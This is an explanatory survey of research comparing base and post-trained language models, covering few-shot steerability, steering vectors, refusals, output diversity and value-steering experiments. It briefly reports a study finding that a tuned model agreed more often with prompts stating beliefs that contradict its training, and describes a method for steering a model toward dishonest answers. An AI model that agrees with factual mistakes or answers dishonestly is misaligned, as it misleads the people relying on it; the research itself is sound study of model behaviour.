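"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from web forums and how-to guides, and the research team wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers rated the model's answers equal to or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%. They preferred GPT-4's answers in the other 57%.

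Lin and colleagues took answers written by the chat version of Llama 2 7B and checked, at each token, what the base version would have written next. The base model's top choice was the same 77.7% of the time, and the chat model's token was among its top three 92.2% of the time. Where the two differed, the token was often a word like "However" or "Thank", or part of a disclaimer. These figures overstate how closely the base model would match the chat model on its own, because at every position it was given everything the chat model had written so far. Without that text, it would depart from the chat model's answer about once every four or five tokens, and one early departure can turn an answer into a list of further questions.

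Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They trained base models in ways that should not have taught them to follow instructions, then had an automated judge compare each model's answers with those of a normally tuned copy. A score of 50% would mean equal quality.

| What they did to Llama 2 7B | Wins against the normally tuned copy |
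|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% |
| Trained it on good answers with the questions removed | 43.3% |
| Trained it on math word problems only | 23.7% |
| Trained it on poems only | 22.9% |
| Trained it on chess games only | 2.1% |
| Added three hand-written rules, with no training | 24.4% |

The rules gradually raised the probability of stopping, penalized repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. None of them concerned the content of any question. A model trained only on poems would still write a recipe if asked for one.

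Hewitt and colleagues also found that the base model, before any tuning, gave a question's own answer a higher probability than a good answer to a different question 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. In terms of the mixture of writers, the base model could already match answers to questions, but it put too little weight on writers who answer them. Several quite different interventions will increase that weight. An automated judge's bias toward assistant-like prose may have inflated the percentages based on its ratings, but it can't explain why the poetry-trained model wrote recipes at all.

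Math is where the hypothesis has the most trouble. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how far a base model gets from shallow changes alone. They were enough to make it safe and inoffensive, but a gap remained on math and truthfulness. The changes affected only the model's last step, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that nothing makes this particular step the right definition of "superficial". They propose measuring the amount of added information instead:

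complexity of a task at score d, given a model = length of the shortest program that reaches score d using that model

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's weights, all in compressed form. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the reported programs are the shortest ones found.

The base models tested started below 30% on grade-school math problems, but a program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, brought the largest one, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Reaching the best possible score took much larger programs. The smaller Olmo 3 7B needed about 0.6 megabytes for math and 3 megabytes for following instructions, and the math scores of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, stopped improving only at about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, making the program larger than roughly a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training also raised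 SmolLM3's best math score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make existing ability easier to reach. Part of that gain may come from practice, because the developers had included training problems for both the math and instruction-following tests in the post-training data.

LIMA's claim therefore looks about right for the form of an answer but too strong for the highest scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure is also close to a measure of steerability, since it counts how much a user must add to get a given result. But it counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it, and a one-sentence prompt can take a week to discover.

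### Steering vectors

A prompt works from outside the model. Another method changes the model's internal state while it runs. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a second list of the same length, which a researcher adds to the first:

new activations = old activations + strength × steering vector

Adding a steering vector to a model's activations leaves its weights unchanged, and the user can remove the vector or change its strength at any time. For example, if activations along some direction track whether the text sounds angry, adding a vector in that direction should make the model's writing angrier.

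Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction of this kind for assistants. They had three chat-tuned models answer the same questions as themselves and as up to 275 characters, including a jester and a ghost, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Steering base models along this direction mostly promoted helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. In the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the main axes of variation between characters were nearly identical to those in the chat version. Both versions processed text that the chat version had written, which probably made the match closer.

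The most direct attempt to turn a base model into an assistant this way is a 2026 LessWrong post, *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*. The experimenter froze the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, and trained one steering vector for each of its 36 layers. The better runs used three vectors per layer, added at different points in the layer's computation, for a total of 108 vectors and about 276,000 adjustable numbers.

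The experimenter trained the vectors on conversations from Tulu 3, a public dataset for tuning assistants. Training used ordinary next-token prediction but updated only the vectors, not the model's weights. A penalty kept the vectors from growing too large. Training took between 15 minutes and three hours on a home graphics card.

The steered model followed instructions and called itself an AI assistant. It also often ended its turn by producing the special token that marks the end of a message, which the base model did much less reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the runs on 25 short conversations for instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and turn-ending, and the best scored close to Qwen's own chat-tuned version. The grades did not cover how the model described itself, so that claim comes from the experimenter's observation.

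The model's main remaining weakness was failing to end its turn. With one of the better sets of vectors, trained on 1,250 conversations, it typically got through six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's messages as well. This happened sooner when requests were repetitive, such as one sum after another. Training on 20,000 conversations made the problem worse, perhaps because the vectors were also learning to predict what users type. At three times the vectors' normal strength, the model tended to answer in Spanish, and above about four times it stopped immediately. The experimenter warns that the grades are rough and didn't always match their impression from using the model. Memory limits restricted the work to one small model and to passages of 256 tokens.

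The post's evidence doesn't fully support its title. The experiment trained the vectors on post-training data, using nearly the same procedure as supervised fine-tuning, so it replaced post-training with a very small version of it. At two bytes per number, the vectors take up about half a megabyte. The result is still striking, and it fits the conclusion of Vergara-Browne and colleagues that assistant behavior takes little added information. It doesn't show that the assistant was already in the base model, because some of what the vectors added may have come from Tulu 3.

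### A base model that did not respond

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its method adjusts how a model's layers process their input, so that one setting pushes the model's answers toward honesty and the reverse setting toward dishonesty. Clark trained it without sample answers, using 800 pairs of unfinished prompts that differed only in whether they called the model honest or dishonest.

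The test was a set of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas with yes-or-no answers. Clark's score adds answers that flip in the intended direction, subtracts those that flip the wrong way, and deducts for flips on unrelated questions such as the model's favorite color. A method that flips 20% of answers correctly and 25% wrongly gets zero. The small chat-tuned model Gemma 3 1B scored 31.2.

Clark also ran the test on OLMo 3 7B, because the Allen Institute publishes a copy of the model from each stage of training. The base version scored 0.0. The version after supervised fine-tuning scored 1.8, the finished chat version 0.3, and a version trained to reason through problems 6.4. Clark suggests that the base model failed because it doesn't follow instructions well.

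That explanation is plausible, because the method relies on instruction following both when it learns from paired prompts and when it tests the result. A chat-tuned model treats "You are dishonest" as a description of the character it should play. A base model may treat it as a line of dialogue by anyone, which leaves little for the method to learn from the paired prompts. The test then requires a yes or a no, but a base model may write a third dilemma instead. Neither problem applied to the Qwen3 vectors, which were derived from complete conversations showing how an assistant replies and tested by whether the model replied that way.

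The Qwen3 experiment tests whether a base model can become an assistant, while Clark's tests whether someone can shift the values of a model that already answers like an assistant. A base model could easily pass the first test and fail the second. It would help to show OLMo 3's base version a few answered dilemmas before testing it, or to fit assistant vectors first and apply Clark's method on top of them.

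The base version's score of zero is also weak evidence that base models are special. Clark's scores typically vary by 5 to 7 points when training starts from a different random state, which is about as large as the range of the OLMo 3 results. The finished chat version scored 0.3, barely above the base version.

### What "base" means now

All of these results depend on the base model's pretraining data. The data for a model trained in 2020 included almost no chatbot conversations, while the data for a recent one may include many, along with instruction data that its developer added on purpose.

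*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts telltale chatbot phrases in open datasets. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, which predates ChatGPT. In Dolma, a newer dataset from the Allen Institute, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens. In a supervised fine-tuning dataset, it occurs 2,664 times per billion, nearly 10,000 times as often. So web text contains some chatbot boilerplate but not much, although counting a single phrase will miss most of what chatbots have written.

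Instruction data is probably the larger influence. Readers of *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the pretraining data for Alibaba's Qwen2 included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. If the same is true of Qwen3, pretraining had already taught it part of the behavior that the steering vectors were meant to produce. Because of this concern, Hewitt and colleagues repeated their main tests on an early OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data. Training it on answers alone still raised its win rate from 4.7% to 43.7%, so their finding doesn't depend on deliberately included instruction data.

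Refusals are a good test of whether a base model can already act as an assistant, since most people assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat-tuned counterparts. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so they probably missed some. They also warn against relying on the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot. The prompts labeled the speakers as a user and an assistant, so the models were continuing a conversation that already included an assistant.

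Two of the three base models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, date from after ChatGPT, and their refusals often sounded like a chatbot's. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet it still refused about half the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat-tuned counterpart gave long moral explanations. Internal evidence suggested that tuning strengthened a mechanism the base model already had in Qwen and Gemma, but built something partly new in LLaMA 1. The date of LLaMA 1's training data may not explain these differences, because it is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request.

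A later check, reported in the comments, found that Pythia 12B refused 13% of the requests. Its training data, the Pile, never includes the standard chatbot disclaimer, so it can't have copied its refusals from ChatGPT. One reader attributed the refusals to the fact that human assistants often refuse harmful instructions. Another added that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". Both comments fit the consultants and coaches that Lu and colleagues found, and some of the assistant's character may come from ordinary writing about helpful people.

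A recent base model's head start as an assistant is a drawback for users who want it to play a different role. In the earlier example, a base model was equally likely to write as the bad-tempered reviewer or as the assistant. If pretraining has already made the assistant more likely, a user who wants the reviewer will need more sample reviews than with GPT-3.

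## More than 90 tasks that require fitting a new pattern

Many users want something other than an assistant's answer, such as text that fits one particular person or a hundred usable names for a product. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and chat-tuned models on more than 90 tasks of this sort. Base models usually did better, but they needed examples in the prompt.

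### Skills and steering

The examples in a few-shot prompt can serve two purposes. Suppose a prompt contains three English sentences with their French translations. The model learned to translate in pretraining, so the examples only show that the user wants a translation. Sorensen and colleagues call this capability elicitation. Being confident in the right translation doesn't hurt the model's performance here, and a plain instruction usually works as well as the examples.

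Suppose the prompt contains one person's politeness ratings, including a 5 out of 5 for a friendly greeting with some playful swearing. Most people would rate that greeting lower, so to predict this person's next rating, the model has to move away from the answer it would normally give. Sorensen and colleagues call this ability in-context steerability. In the mixture-of-writers view, the model must start with some weight on many different raters and then shift that weight at the right speed.

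They also measure two properties that matter when a request has many acceptable answers. Coverage of valid outputs is how much of the acceptable range a model produces over many samples. Distributional alignment is how closely the spread of its answers matches a target spread.

In one task, an urn holds 1 red ball, 2 blue, 4 orange and 6 yellow, and the model has to draw one at random and name its color. A model that names the four colors equally often covers every color but gets the proportions wrong. A model that always answers "yellow" gives the best single guess but fails on both coverage and proportions.

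### A traveler who likes stopovers

Sorensen and colleagues built the tasks, which they call Spectrum Suite, from more than 40 datasets. Many tasks contain one identifiable person's answers, such as survey responses, film ratings or judgments about hate speech. Others are collections of interchangeable texts, including haiku and quiz questions, or draws from a random process such as a biased coin. Every task consists of an optional description followed by a series of inputs and outputs. The suite has about 50,000 such series. The team kept 11,300 of them, taken from separate sources, for testing.

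In one test task, an invented traveler chooses among three flights. Each input gives the flights' departure times, durations, numbers of stops and prices, and the output is the number of the chosen flight. In one series, the traveler turns down a nonstop flight of 3 hours 12 minutes for $790 and takes a slower one with a stop for $860. In all ten choices, this traveler picks a flight with the most stops, or tied for the most. Almost everything written about air travel suggests that people prefer fewer stops, so a model can only learn this traveler's preference from the examples.

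The test used three model families in both base and chat-tuned versions: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads some of the examples and predicts the next output, and its score is the loss:

loss = − ln P(actual output | description, earlier examples)

A lower loss is better. For tasks with a small set of possible answers, Sorensen and colleagues also recorded accuracy, or how often the model's top choice was right. They averaged both scores over different numbers of examples, from one up to as many as fit in 1,024 tokens. To avoid handicapping the chat-tuned models, they tried three prompt formats and reported each model's results with its best format. Llama's chat-tuned version did best with the plain format meant for base models.

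### Accuracy and confidence

Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 comparisons, raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33. Sorensen and colleagues give the total as 76, but these counts add up to 75, or 25 tasks for each of three model families. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, a task close to what developers tune these models for.

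The biased coin task is a good example because it requires no knowledge of the world. The model sees a run of flips and should predict whichever side has come up more often. In Sorensen and colleagues' per-task results, Gemma's base version was right 71.8% of the time and its chat-tuned version 59.7%. Qwen dropped from 72.6% to 68.4%, while Llama hardly changed. No model did well on the flights task. The base versions got 41% to 44% right and the chat-tuned versions about 40% to 41%, compared with 33% for guessing.

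To check whether chat-tuned models are generally bad with few-shot prompts, the team repeated the experiment on eight ordinary benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and reading comprehension. Tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons, made no significant difference in 13 and lowered it in 2. One comparison is missing from this count too. The tuned models could still use examples to identify the task, but they had trouble with examples that contradicted what they would otherwise have predicted.

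Tuning had a much larger effect on loss than on accuracy. For Gemma and Qwen, tuning made the loss worse in all 50 comparisons. For Llama, the loss was worse in 11, about the same in 11 and better in 3. On tasks with free-text answers, tuning made the loss worse in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in only 2.

One task is to predict how strongly a British participant agrees with a statement, on a seven-point scale. Gemma's chat-tuned and base versions were about equally accurate, at 22.4% and 24.4%, but their losses were 10.5 and 2.5. On average (a geometric mean), the chat-tuned model gave the participant's actual answer a probability of about 1 in 36,000, compared with 1 in 12 for the base model. Even the base model did worse than the 1 in 7 from guessing evenly among the options, presumably in part because it put some probability on text that wasn't one of them.

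A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be right 70% of the time. To measure this, Sorensen and colleagues sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap in each bin:

calibration error = sum over bins b of (share of predictions in b) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

For distributional alignment they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the model's spread of answers Q with the target spread P by measuring how far each is from their average M:

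divergence = ½ × sum of P(i) ln(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ × sum of Q(i) ln(Q(i)/M(i))

It is zero when the two spreads match. The table gives a sample of the results, and lower is better throughout.

| | Gemma, base | Gemma, chat | Qwen, base | Qwen, chat | Llama, base | Llama, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, flights | 0.040 | 0.271 | 0.035 | 0.228 | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| Divergence, survey answers by country | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.108 | 0.163 |
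| Divergence, urn | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.086 |

On the flights task, the chat-tuned Gemma's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 27 percentage points. On all five tasks tested, Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated after chat tuning. Llama was better calibrated on four of the five, so chat tuning doesn't always worsen calibration. Sorensen and colleagues write that divergence was higher on every task after tuning, but their figures contain one exception in 21, Llama on the urn task.

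The divergence scores also overstate how well the base models do. These prompts had a description and no examples, and the base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers. Sorensen and colleagues discarded the rest and rescaled what was left. A researcher who can read a model's probabilities can do this easily, but someone who sees only the text would have to discard about half of the outputs.

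Two papers from 2026 found similar patterns with other tests. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made models more confident on every multiple-choice benchmark tested, without a corresponding gain in accuracy. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested prompts expressing beliefs that contradict what the model learned in training. Base models generally went along with the prompt at least as often as their tuned versions. The main exception was Qwen3 8B, whose tuned version agreed 18.1% more. Users want a model to go along with a prompt that describes an odd traveler, but less so with one that contains a factual mistake.

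### The crossover in yield

Sorensen and colleagues tested coverage with 22 small tasks whose answers a program can check, such as naming a car brand, a chemical element or a prime number. They sampled each model 100 times per task at a temperature of 1. Validity is the share of samples that meet the request, and diversity is the share of valid samples that differ from one another. Yield is the number of distinct valid outputs:

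yield = number of samples × validity × diversity

These are the average yields over all tasks and families.

| What the prompt contained | Base models | Chat-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| A description | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples, no description | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| A description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

The chat-tuned models produced twice as many distinct valid outputs as the base models when given only a description, but the base models produced nearly twice as many as the chat-tuned ones when given three examples instead.

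Base and chat-tuned models have low scores in the first row for opposite reasons. One of the descriptions is just "Car brand." A base model may treat this as a label on a form or a line in an advertisement, and fewer than 20% of the base models' outputs were valid. More than 70% of the chat-tuned models' outputs were valid, but for Gemma and Qwen only about 5% of the valid outputs were distinct. If 14 of a base model's 100 outputs are car brands and 6 of those are different, its yield is 6. A chat-tuned model that names a real brand in 95 of 100 outputs but repeats the same 6 brands also has a yield of 6.

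Three examples raise the base models' validity a lot, and diversity stays above 40%. For instance, "Acura", "Ford" and "Tesla" on separate lines make another car brand the obvious continuation without favoring any particular one. The chat-tuned models gain much less because most of their outputs were already valid. The examples make their outputs somewhat more varied, but their yield stays below 30. Adding the description to the examples gives the base models another 7 distinct outputs and the chat-tuned models none.

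The base models given only a description have a large steerability gap, in Vafa and colleagues' terms. Typing three car brands as examples takes a few seconds and closes most of that gap. Writing the examples would take longer if each one were a short story.

The model families behind these averages differed widely. Gemma's and Qwen's chat-tuned versions had a yield of only 5 or 6 from a description, while Llama's had 24, so Llama accounts for the chat-tuned models' entire lead in the first row. Qwen apparently had no crossover, because its base version seems to have had a yield of about 10 from the description alone, more than its chat-tuned version. This fits the evidence that Qwen's pretraining data includes instructions. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Qwen's base version scored 73%, compared with 44% for Gemma's and 30% for Llama's.

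The yields look low partly because many tasks have few possible answers. There are 25 prime numbers below 100, and a program that picked at random from the 50 US states, with equal probability, would name about 43 different ones in 100 tries. The scoring counts any difference in spelling as a new output, so "Kentucky" and "KY" count as two where the task allows both.

A more practical objection is that nobody needs 100 separate requests to get a list of states, since a chat-tuned model will write the whole list if asked. Sorensen and colleagues cite several papers in which asking for many outputs in one reply reduced mode collapse. Their test is more relevant to outputs too long to fit together in one reply, and to a product whose users each ask once and shouldn't all get the same answer.

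### Open-ended requests

A program can check states and prime numbers, but it can't check the answers to most requests. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on open-ended requests with many good answers, such as shopping recommendations and questions of opinion. It found that all of the current best models were much less varied than human writers. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. Showing a model its earlier answers and asking for another one made its answers more varied.

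*String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes the benchmark's two scores. The diversity score is the number of distinct answers, as grouped by a classifier trained to recognize answers that are effectively the same, so a reworded joke doesn't count as a second joke. The second score adds up the quality of each new answer, giving less weight to later ones on the assumption that users run out of patience. With a patience factor of 0.8, which the benchmark uses, a fifth answer counts about 41% as much as the first.

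Sorensen and colleagues took 100 prompts each from NoveltyBench and Infinite-Chats-Eval and sampled four answers to each prompt from the Gemma models. Four people judged each answer, which counted as valid if at least three accepted it. The base model got a prompt much like URIAL, with up to four example exchanges between a user and an assistant. With these examples, more than 40% of its answers were valid. The chat-tuned model had a larger share of valid answers, but the base model's answers were so much more varied that it had the higher yield on both sets.

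This is a poor trade for someone who wants one answer, because more than a third of the base model's replies, and possibly over half, are unusable. It makes sense for someone who will read several drafts and keep the best, or who has a program to filter out the failures.

### Training for a spread of answers

Sorensen and colleagues also used the suite to train models, in the hope of combining the base model's variety with the chat-tuned model's ability to follow a description. The method, Spectrum Tuning, starts from a base model and works as follows:

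1. Pick a task and write its description at the top of the training text. One time in five, leave the description out.
2. Shuffle the task's examples and add them one after another, each ending with a stop marker.
3. Have the model predict the whole text, but compute the loss only on the outputs and their stop markers. The description and the inputs are there for the model to read, not to imitate. If the description is missing, skip the first output too, since nothing in the text could have predicted it.
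4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss, then move on to another task. Go through the data once.

The shuffling matters most. One training task lists the countries of Asia in random order. When the model has to predict the first country, it has only the description, and any country might come next. Its expected loss is

expected loss = − sum over countries i of P(i) ln Q(i)

where P is how often each country comes first and Q is the model's prediction. The loss is lowest when Q equals P. With four equally likely outputs, an even prediction has a loss of 1.39. A model that puts 97% on one of them and 1% on each of the others has an expected loss of 3.46, because it is badly wrong three times out of four. Always giving the same answer is therefore costly in this kind of training. A reward model that scores one answer at a time never imposes that cost, as Christiano pointed out about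 the GPT-3 models.

Later outputs train steerability. Once three of the traveler's choices are in context, the easiest way for the model to reduce its loss on the fourth is to infer what this traveler likes. Repeating this across thousands of people and random processes trains the model to adjust its predictions by the right amount.

The resulting models had an average yield of 36.7 from a description alone, compared with 5.8 for the base models and 11.7 for the chat-tuned ones. More than 60% of their outputs were valid, and about half of those were distinct. With a description and three examples, their yield was 49.2, compared with 44.2 for the base models. When Sorensen and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 and let each model use its best one, the new models still had the highest yield in eight of nine cases.

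The gains in prediction were smaller. On held-out tasks with multiple-choice answers, Spectrum Tuning lowered the loss relative to the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons, but accuracy rose in only 3, fell in 2 and stayed the same in the rest. On free text it mostly matched the base model. Divergence from target distributions fell in 10 of 21 comparisons and rose in 1. Sorensen and colleagues believe theirs is the first method to beat base models at matching distributions on unfamiliar datasets. Sorensen later used the method in a system for predicting individuals' judgments (*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, 2025).

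To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, the team changed them one at a time. The figures are average yields.

| Version | Description | Three examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
| Loss on the first output only | 37.9 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| Loss on the last output only | 17.1 | 35.4 | 39.6 |
| Loss on all of the text | 33.0 | 40.6 | 47.1 |
| Started from the chat-tuned model | 33.4 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
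| Format markers taken from the base model | 28.0 | 30.0 | 33.0 |

Training on the first output alone gives the model practice with descriptions but not with examples, and lowers its yield when the prompt has examples. Training on the last output alone has the opposite effect and does worst when the prompt has only a description. The content of the data also matters. When given a description, models trained on ordinary questions with one right answer had a yield of 12.7, compared with 21.8 for models trained on the same amount of data from Spectrum Suite.

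Sorensen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they started from the chat-tuned models. A single pass through fewer than 39,000 training texts brought back the range missing from these models' usual outputs, so the models must have kept most of it.

The last row, however, shows that the method's success depends partly on values taken from the chat-tuned models. The method marks descriptions, inputs and outputs with special tokens that the base models had never learned to use, so the team copied the starting values for these tokens from the chat-tuned versions. When they used the base models' own values for angle brackets instead, yields with examples fell below those of the untouched base models.

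Spectrum-tuned models also can't replace an assistant. They did about as well as the base model on Infinite-Chats-Eval, and Sorensen and colleagues noticed that they often failed to meet precise requirements such as "in five words" or "in a couple of paragraphs". On IFEval, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 41%, slightly below its base version and about half the chat-tuned version's 81%. Spectrum-tuned models also have no safety training and will try to fit any description they get. Sorensen and colleagues think variety and good single answers might be hard to combine in one model, in which case users would need both kinds of model.

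### Where the variety goes

The experiments covered only models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Sorensen and colleagues see no reason why larger models should behave differently, and Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger models are often less varied gives this some support. But nobody has run the full suite on a large base model and its chat-tuned version. Many companies don't offer access to their base models, so outsiders can't test them.

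The paper also doesn't establish the cause. One hypothesis is that tuning gives models strong expectations that examples can't override, and another is that developers train and test mostly on questions with a single right answer. Sorensen and colleagues also suspect reinforcement learning, because it rewards a model for putting all its probability on the highest-scoring output. They suggested comparing models at each stage of post-training, and two papers from 2026 did so.

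Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to draw repeatedly from simple distributions, such as flips of a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time. They measured the share of probability that would have to move for the results to match the target. This share was about 20% for the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and 34%, 45% and 54% respectively for the tuned versions. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of the increase.

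OLMo 2 got worse at every stage of post-training. The error was 24% for the base model, 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 44% after reinforcement learning. More training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code rather than instructions, sampled from the distributions slightly better than the original base model.

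Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 15 tasks at each stage of several versions of post-training. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of OLMo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Training on answer pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
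|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Model that reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the reasoning model's early loss of variety to its data, since all of its fine-tuning examples came from two other models. The ordinary chat model started from a copy of that fine-tuned model, and training on examples from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. This agrees with the Spectrum Tuning results for chat-tuned models. It is also evidence against blaming reinforcement learning in general. However, the version that skipped the other training stages learned mostly from tasks with checkable answers, and training on human preferences might narrow a model more.

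Losing variety isn't always bad, because some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss again using only correct answers. On IFEval, 83% of the loss remained, so tuning had mostly removed variety among correct answers. On a set of beginner programming problems, only 38% remained, and much of the lost variety had been among programs that didn't work.

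Jang and colleagues also found a workaround for some users of chat-tuned models. When OpenAI's GPT-4o drew one outcome at a time, its error was 52%, and none of the rewordings, demonstrations and reasoning instructions they tried brought it below 43%. But when they asked it to write down the probabilities in a single reply, the error was 3%. A user can therefore ask the model for the probabilities and have an ordinary program draw from them. This works for a coin or a survey question with five options, but it wouldn't work for a short story, because nobody can list all the possible stories with their probabilities.

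## Training a model toward one side of a value disagreement

Comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version can't show which part of the training made steering harder, because the two differ by all of that training. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a more controlled test. They trained existing models to favor one side of a value disagreement and checked during training whether the models would still take the other side when told to.

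Default collapse and steerability loss are separate effects. In default collapse, a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any. In steerability loss, the model no longer adopts a different perspective when explicitly asked. An assistant that suggests recipes with meat until a user mentions being vegan, and then switches, has a narrow default but can still be steered.

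### Questions with two reasonable answers

The questions come from *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark based on Geert Hofstede's account of how national cultures differ. The benchmark has six value dimensions, each with two opposing poles.

| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Equal say, questioning authority | Deference to rank |
| Individualism | Loyalty to the group | Personal choice |
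| Uncertainty avoidance | Comfort with ambiguity | Clear rules and plans |
| Achievement (CDEval's "masculinity") | Care and cooperation | Competition and success |
| Time horizon | Tradition and present benefits | Future rewards |
| Indulgence | Restraint | Enjoyment |

Each question describes an everyday decision and offers two actions, one for each pole. For instance, a traveler can plan the itinerary in advance or leave it open. GPT-4 wrote the 2,953 questions, and people in Wang's research group checked that the situations were realistic and the two options were clearly different. Both answers are reasonable, so there is no factual or ethical reason to reject either one.

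Dierking and colleagues trained on 1,417 of the questions. They held back every question about work or family to see whether the effects would spread to new topics. They also held back a third of the questions on the other five topics.

### The starting models and the training

Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They call all three "base models", meaning only that these were the starting points for their training. GPT-4.1 mini was already chat-tuned, and they don't specify whether they used the pretrained or chat-tuned versions of the other two. The study therefore shows what further one-sided training does to a model, but doesn't compare base models with chat-tuned ones.

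For each dimension, they trained one copy of the model toward each pole, for a total of 12 runs per setup. They trained all three models with supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model the target pole's answer to every question. They trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For Llama-3.1, they also used RLHF, with a reward model trained on such pairs.

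"Training pressure" is the study's term for how hard the training pushes toward the target pole. The researchers increased it by training for longer or, with DPO and RLHF, by weakening the penalty for departing from the starting model. A setting called β controls this penalty, and a higher β makes it weaker. The same β doesn't represent the same pressure in DPO as in RLHF. The researchers ran each setup only once, so the study can't show how much the results vary by chance.

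At each checkpoint, the researchers measured three things:

- **Default behavior:** How often does the model choose the trained pole's answer when the prompt names no perspective?
- **Steering:** Does the model follow an instruction to answer according to a given pole? The instruction is forceful, and warns that an answer inconsistent with the stated principle is wrong.
- **Recognition:** Given a description of a pole, can the model pick out the answer that matches it?

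A question counts as steerable only if the model follows the instruction for both poles, and the same rule applies to recognition. A model that guessed at random would therefore pass about 25% of questions. A score near zero means the model chooses the same answer whichever pole the prompt describes.

### The default moves first

Before training, Llama-3.1 could be steered on 88% of the held-out questions and passed the recognition test on 76%. After three passes of supervised fine-tuning, it chose the trained pole by default on nearly every question. Steering fell to 0.9% and recognition to 11%. The results were almost the same for work and family, the topics that were not in the training data.

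The researchers also removed the answer options and asked for a few sentences of explanation. Another language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the pole in question.

| Llama-3.1, supervised fine-tuning | Before training | After 48 updates | After 1,314 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable multiple-choice questions | 88% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Written answers, no instruction: agreement with the trained pole | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 |
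| Written answers, told to take the opposing pole: agreement with that pole | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 |

A full run took 1,314 to 1,524 updates, so most of the shift in the default came in the first few percent of training. The model had trained only on multiple-choice questions, but its written opinions shifted too.

The model stayed much easier to steer in written answers than in multiple-choice ones. After 1,314 updates, it chose the option for the side it was trained toward on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instruction, but its written answers still leaned toward the opposing side when it was instructed to take that side. GPT-4.1 mini's written answers also stayed easy to steer until the last two checkpoints. Someone asking for an essay or advice would therefore lose less control over the answers than the multiple-choice results suggest.

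DPO gives the best evidence that a model's default can collapse while the model stays steerable. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every β tested, but the model could still be steered on more than 80% of questions at a β of 0.5, compared with less than 25% at a β of 20. A developer may therefore be able to train in a firm default without giving up steering.

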